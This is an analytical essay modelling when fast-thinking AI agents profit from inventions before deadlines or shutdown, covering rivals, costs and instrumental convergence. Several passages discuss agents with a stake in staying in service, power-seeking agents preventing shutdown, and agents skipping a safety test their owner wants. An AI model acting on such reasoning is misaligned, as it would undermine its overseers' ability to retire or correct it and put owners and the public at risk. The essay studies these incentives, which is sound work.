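Commenters on Forethought's work objected that mines could not keep up. One said it typically takes more than a decade to find and assess a deposit, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. An author replied that a three-year delay does not limit growth to one doubling every three years, since builders can open eight times as many mines in each cycle. This is correct for construction, because in an economy that doubles yearly, builders have to size a mine for demand eight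 times larger than when they start, which is expensive but possible. With a ten-year search for ore, the factor is about a thousand, so the argument holds only if deposits are already known or exploration becomes much faster.

Another commenter argued that solar power sets a firmer limit, because a panel takes one to four years to generate the energy that went into making it. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can replace themselves. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, also by Binder, accepts the principle and puts this energy payback time at about 1.6 years for a solar grid with current technology, which rules out doubling in less than 13 months. But manufacturers build today's panels to last 25 years, and most of their mass is there for durability. Binder designs a thin panel that lasts one year. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, his system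 generates the energy used to make it in about ten days. After he adds factories, construction delays and transport, the shortest doubling time for energy is between ten days and a month.

So most of the one-year wait comes from keeping costs down. Binder's calculation also shows the limits that would remain if cost didn't matter. Refining copper takes about a week. A solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. Making aluminium or iron requires a minimum amount of energy, and the best plants already use only about twice that.

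The design relies on solar materials that nobody yet produces at scale and on decades of engineering advances. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it the only public example its writers know of that works out how long a specific technology would take under explicit assumptions about AI. They consider the more common comparison, with fruit flies that double in days, weak evidence. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder limits the result to energy. He thinks robots and chips could hold growth back more because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing, and he finds them harder to estimate from first principles.

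## Which inventions still pay before a short deadline

A factory that takes three years to build is worthless to an agent with three years left, but a program it can write and test in a week may earn a return for almost the whole period. Most inventions fall between these two, so the agent has to decide whether it can use the result for long enough to recover the cost of developing it.

### The break-even condition

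A project that takes W/s + P calendar years is finished T − W/s − P years before the deadline. If the result brings a gain v for each year of use and costs C to develop, the invention pays when

v × (T − W/s − P) > C.

The condition treats all gains before the deadline as equally valuable, so it leaves out discounting.

Suppose the ten-year invention, with eight years of thought and two of waiting, costs 1.5 units and returns 1 unit a month, so it takes a month and a half of use to cover its cost. The results for a three-year deadline are as follows.

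| Speed factor s | Ready after (years) | Months of use | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | never finishes |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 11.0 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.008 | 11.9 | 10.4 |

Solving the condition for s gives the lowest speed at which the project is worth starting, W/(T − P − C/v), which is about 9.1 here. An agent at s = 9 would finish in time but lose a little money. Sandberg's paper on fast computation describes a similar threshold, using the example of a weather forecast that is useless if it takes years to calculate but valuable if it takes hours. Far above the threshold, extra speed adds little, and going from s = 100 to s = 1,000 is worth less than one unit.

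The agent also has to start early enough. At s = 100, it can delay the project by about nine and a half months and still break even. But once it has spent the 1.5 units, it should finish even if only a few weeks of use remain, because it can't get the money back by stopping.

With a two-year deadline, the invention isn't worthwhile at any speed unless the agent shortens the waiting, which alone takes two years. If twenty more years of thought cut the waiting to one year, an agent at s = 100 finishes in 1.28 years and has 8.6 months left to use the invention. At s = 10, this plan takes 3.8 years and misses the deadline. The plan is worthwhile only at s = 32 or higher.

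### When thinking costs money

So far the cost has stayed at 1.5 units however much the agent thinks. If instead materials cost 0.7 units and each subjective year of thought costs 0.1, the original plan still costs 1.5 units, but the plan with 28 years of thought costs 3.5. The longer plan's net gain before a two-year deadline, at s = 100, then falls from 7.1 units to 5.1. If each year of thought cost 0.3 units, the longer plan would cost 9.1 units and lose money.

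The price of thought also changes the exchange rule, by which extra thought is worth buying if it takes less calendar time than the waiting it removes. Let c be the price of a subjective year of thought, and suppose that w extra years of it remove Δ years of waiting from a project that would meet its deadline anyway. The agent gains v(Δ − w/s) and pays cw, so the trade is worth making when

w < sΔ / (1 + cs/v).

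When thought is free, this reduces to the original rule. With c = 0.1 and v = 12 units a year, an agent at s = 100 should spend at most 55 subjective years to save one year of waiting, instead of almost 100. As s grows, the limit rises only to vΔ/c, which is 120 years here. A very fast agent with a tight budget may therefore have to accept some waits even though it has time to think of a way around them.

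The cost rises much faster if the operator has to keep the agent running through the waits. The table compares the two arrangements for the original plan and a three-year deadline.

| Speed factor s | Net gain if the agent pauses during waits | Net gain if it runs through them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| 22 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5 | −10.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | −189.6 |

If the agent can't pause, the best speed factor is about 22. Above that, keeping the agent running while it waits costs the operator more than finishing sooner earns. The loss disappears if the agent has other useful work to do while it waits, since that work can cover the cost of the computing.

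### A fixed date or an uncertain shutdown

Some deadlines are part of the goal. An agent told to maximise a company's profit by the end of 2028 gains nothing from a product that goes on sale in 2029, even if the agent is still running then. In such cases T is known, so the break-even condition applies directly.

An agent that expects its operator to shut it down may not know when. A simple model gives it the same chance of a shutdown every month. If its average remaining life is L years, its chance of still running after D years is e^(−D/L), and the expected net gain from starting a project of length D is

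vL × e^(−D/L) − C,

assuming that the agent pays the whole cost at the start and gains nothing after its shutdown.

| Speed factor s | Fixed date in 3 years | Random shutdown, 3 years on average | Random shutdown, 1 year on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never finishes | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 12.7 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 16.9 | 0.1 |

An uncertain shutdown date is much better for the project than a fixed date with the same average, because the agent may run for many more years and keep using the invention. But if the average is one year, an extremely fast agent still barely breaks even, since it has only a 14 per cent chance of surviving the two years of waiting.

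Sandberg makes a related point about secrets, which leak at unpredictable times. If a secret has a half-life of one year, a computer that can break its encryption in ten years instead of twenty is almost no use. The chance that the secret hasn't already leaked when the code is broken rises only from about one in a million to one in a thousand.

Current AI models can have short lives. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after the date in the model's name, and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, less than fifteen months after the date in its name. For its newest models, Anthropic says only that retirement will come no sooner than about a year after release. It gives at least 60 days' notice. With the gain and cost used above, an agent with only those 60 days left could still profit from an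 invention that was ready within two weeks.

A project can continue after the agent working on it is retired. Anthropic keeps the weights of its retired models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and hopes to make past models available again. A newer model can also take over the experiments and records. The retirement date hardly matters to an agent whose goal is for the invention to exist, as long as someone finishes the work. It is a real deadline for an agent whose goal counts only what it achieves while running, and that agent also has a reason to stay in service. At s = 100, moving the deadline for the example project from two years to three is worth 9.5 units to it.

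Products can also lose value before anything replaces them, because buyers wait for the next version. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models firms that can adopt AI fully now, run a small pilot or wait. If a firm that commits now would capture little of the later progress, the prospect of better models makes full adoption less attractive today. In this "AI waiting paradox", as the paper calls it, progress makes AI more valuable but also gives firms more reason to delay buying it. An inventor in a fast-moving field may therefore start making sales well after the invention is ready.

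### When rivals think fast too

The gains from an invention can also end when a rival arrives, and the rival may be thinking faster too. Sandberg reports Bostrom's account of how to measure a discovery's value in this situation. A discovery makes some information arrive earlier than it otherwise would, so its value is that of having the solution sooner, not that of the solution itself.

In the example, if a rival with speed factor r starts the same project on the same day, the agent's lead is

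W/s − W/r

years behind the rival when this is positive, and ahead by the same amount when it is negative. The waiting time cancels out because both have to wait. In the table, the agent is always ten times faster than its rival, the project has no other deadline, and the gain ends when the rival finishes.

| Rival's speed factor | Agent's speed factor | Agent's lead | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
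| 1 | 10 | 7.2 years | 84.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.6 months | 7.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 26 days | −0.6 |

The relative advantage is the same in every row, but the lead in calendar time shrinks tenfold each time both sides become ten times faster. In the last row, the lead is too short to recover the cost. A fast agent that expects its rivals to speed up should therefore prefer problems they are not working on.

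*Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a post on the Progress Forum, makes a similar point about human research. Members of large research communities often race to find the same ideas and duplicate much of each other's work, while some inventions could have come a century earlier than they did. The post gives the example of Montague, who applied tools from logic to a different field where, according to the post, nobody else would have used them for a long time. A commenter agreed that the time gained is close to zero when two groups are close to making the same discovery, but argued that having several groups that understand a discovery well makes further discoveries more likely. If so, the table understates what the world gains from duplicated research, though the inventor doesn't necessarily receive any of that gain.

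Leads in AI are already short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If an invention earned 1 unit a month only while such a lead lasted, it would barely recover a cost of 1.5 units in seven weeks, and in four months it would make a profit of 2.5 units. Companies keep earning from models that have lost first place, so these figures are a pessimistic guide to how long an invention pays.

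An inventor may still race for a very short lead if the winner takes everything, for example through a patent. Suppose two agents at s = 10 compete for a prize of 10 units and split it if they tie. Each has already committed to spending 1.5 units and can spend another 3 to reach s = 100.

| | Rival stays at s = 10 | Rival moves to s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays at s = 10 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| Agent moves to s = 100 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

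Each agent does better by speeding up, whatever its rival does, so both pay for speed and each ends up with 0.5 units instead of 3.5. The public gets the invention 8.6 months sooner, which may be worth the 6 units the two agents spent. But if they sped up from s = 100 to s = 1,000 for the same prize and at the same price, the public would gain only 26 days. Sandberg likewise expects competitors in winner-take-all markets to push their speed past the efficient level.

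Faster computers can also be a reason to delay a project. Gottbrath and colleagues (1999) showed in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* that a large enough calculation finishes sooner if its owner waits for a faster computer before starting.

### Skipping the test

An agent can shorten a project by skipping an experiment and accepting a higher risk of failure. Suppose the invention's two years of waiting are two year-long experiments, the second of which finds and fixes any remaining faults. Without the second experiment, the invention is ready after 1.08 years at s = 100 but has only a 40 per cent chance of working.

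| Deadline | Expected net gain with the test | Expected net gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | never finishes | 2.9 |
| 3 years | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| 10 years | 93.5 | 41.3 |

The gamble is better for any deadline shorter than about two years and nine months. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) derives a similar effect for agents with limited budgets, whose best policy can shift from taking risks over a short horizon to avoiding them over a long one. According to the paper, this creates a conflict when people care about a longer horizon than the agent they employ does. In the example, an owner who plans to use the invention for ten years wants the test, while an agent with a two-year deadline wants to skip it.

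Competition strengthens the temptation. Sandberg cites a model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI, safety work slows each team down, and the race tends to produce unsafe AI. The calculation above leaves out any harm a faulty invention does to other people. For a drug or a new AI system, that harm may matter far more than a few months of use.

### The pull towards better technology

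Bostrom has argued that some things, such as resources, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence and often count better technology among these things. Short deadlines weaken the case for technology, because an invention that helps with almost any goal can still arrive too late for a particular agent.

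*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes between the claim that something would help with many goals and the claim that many agents would pursue it. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he has other values too. The break-even condition gives a different reason to separate the two claims, since even an agent with a single goal should not spend resources on an invention it has no time to use.

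Thorstad also examines a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states and receives rewards. For most possible rewards, it does at least as well by keeping more options open, however heavily it discounts the future. But the result doesn't show how much reward an impatient agent would give up to keep those options. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents tend to accumulate resources, but they limit this claim to agents that hardly discount the future. A short deadline is an extreme form of discounting, so the conjecture doesn't cover agents that face one.

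Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but also proves that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give unless one knows something about its goals. For example, suppose an agent at s = 100 has three years before a deadline and can either buy existing machines now or develop better ones that are ready after 25 months. It should buy the existing machines if its goal depends on what it produces in the first year, and develop the new ones if its goal depends on what it produces in the last month.

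Tarsney thinks the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Such an agent might be able to prevent its own shutdown or hold back its rivals, and would then have time for much longer projects. Any deadline written into its goal would still apply.

For agents without that kind of power, the break-even condition suggests which technologies are still worth developing. According to Sandberg, Bostrom gives priority to valuable problems that extra effort solves much sooner, and faster computing moves many computational problems into that group. The table applies the condition to cases from the earlier sections, assuming a very fast agent that needs a month and a half of use to break even.

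| Project | Waiting that remains | Pays before a one-year deadline? | Pays before a three-year deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a computer can check | hours | yes | yes |
| Program the agent can test itself | hours to weeks | yes | yes |
| Better plan for existing machines | little | yes | yes |
| Improved enzyme from an automated laboratory | four weeks | yes | yes |
| Chip from an existing factory, right first time | about five months | yes | yes |
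| Vaccine at the pace of 2020 | eleven months | no | yes |
| New chip-packaging plant | about three years | no | no |
| Medicine tested in the usual way | 10.5 years | no | no |

The real projects differ in cost and income, so the table shows only whether time rules them out. An agent with a year left has good reason to improve software, prove theorems, plan better and use existing laboratories and factories in new ways, but not to build a factory or develop an ordinary medicine for its own use before the deadline.

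Someone who thinks fast thought lengthens the horizon would object that the table treats the waits as fixed. An intelligent reasoner "doesn't have to sit there idle", as If Anyone Builds It puts it, and can look for another route. The objection is strong when a project only just misses its deadline. In the example with a two-year deadline, an agent at s = 100 breaks even if a shortcut removes two and a half months of waiting, so it should look for one before giving up.

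The case is much weaker for a medicine. To break even before a three-year deadline, the agent would have to cut the usual 10.5 years of trials and review by almost three-quarters. Moderna made a deeper cut in 2020, but mainly by using public money to overlap the stages and relying on emergency rules. An agent might think of such a plan, but it would still need a government to agree.

Someone who thinks payback stays tied to the calendar would object that the table is too generous, because inventions rarely earn their full income from the first day. If income climbs steadily from zero to 1 unit a month over four years, as in the earlier example of slow adoption, the total after m months of that climb is m²/96 units. Before a three-year deadline, the agent at s = 100 has eleven months to sell the ten-year invention and earns about 1.3 units, less than its cost of 1.5. Even an infinitely fast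 agent would have only twelve months and would just break even.

Slow adoption can therefore make a project unprofitable even if it would pay were thought and waiting the only delays. Software can more easily pay despite slow adoption. If a software project needed eight years of thought and no waiting, the agent at s = 100 would finish within a month and have almost all three years to sell the result, earning 12.8 units. If the agent used the software itself, it wouldn't have to wait for buyers and would earn 35.
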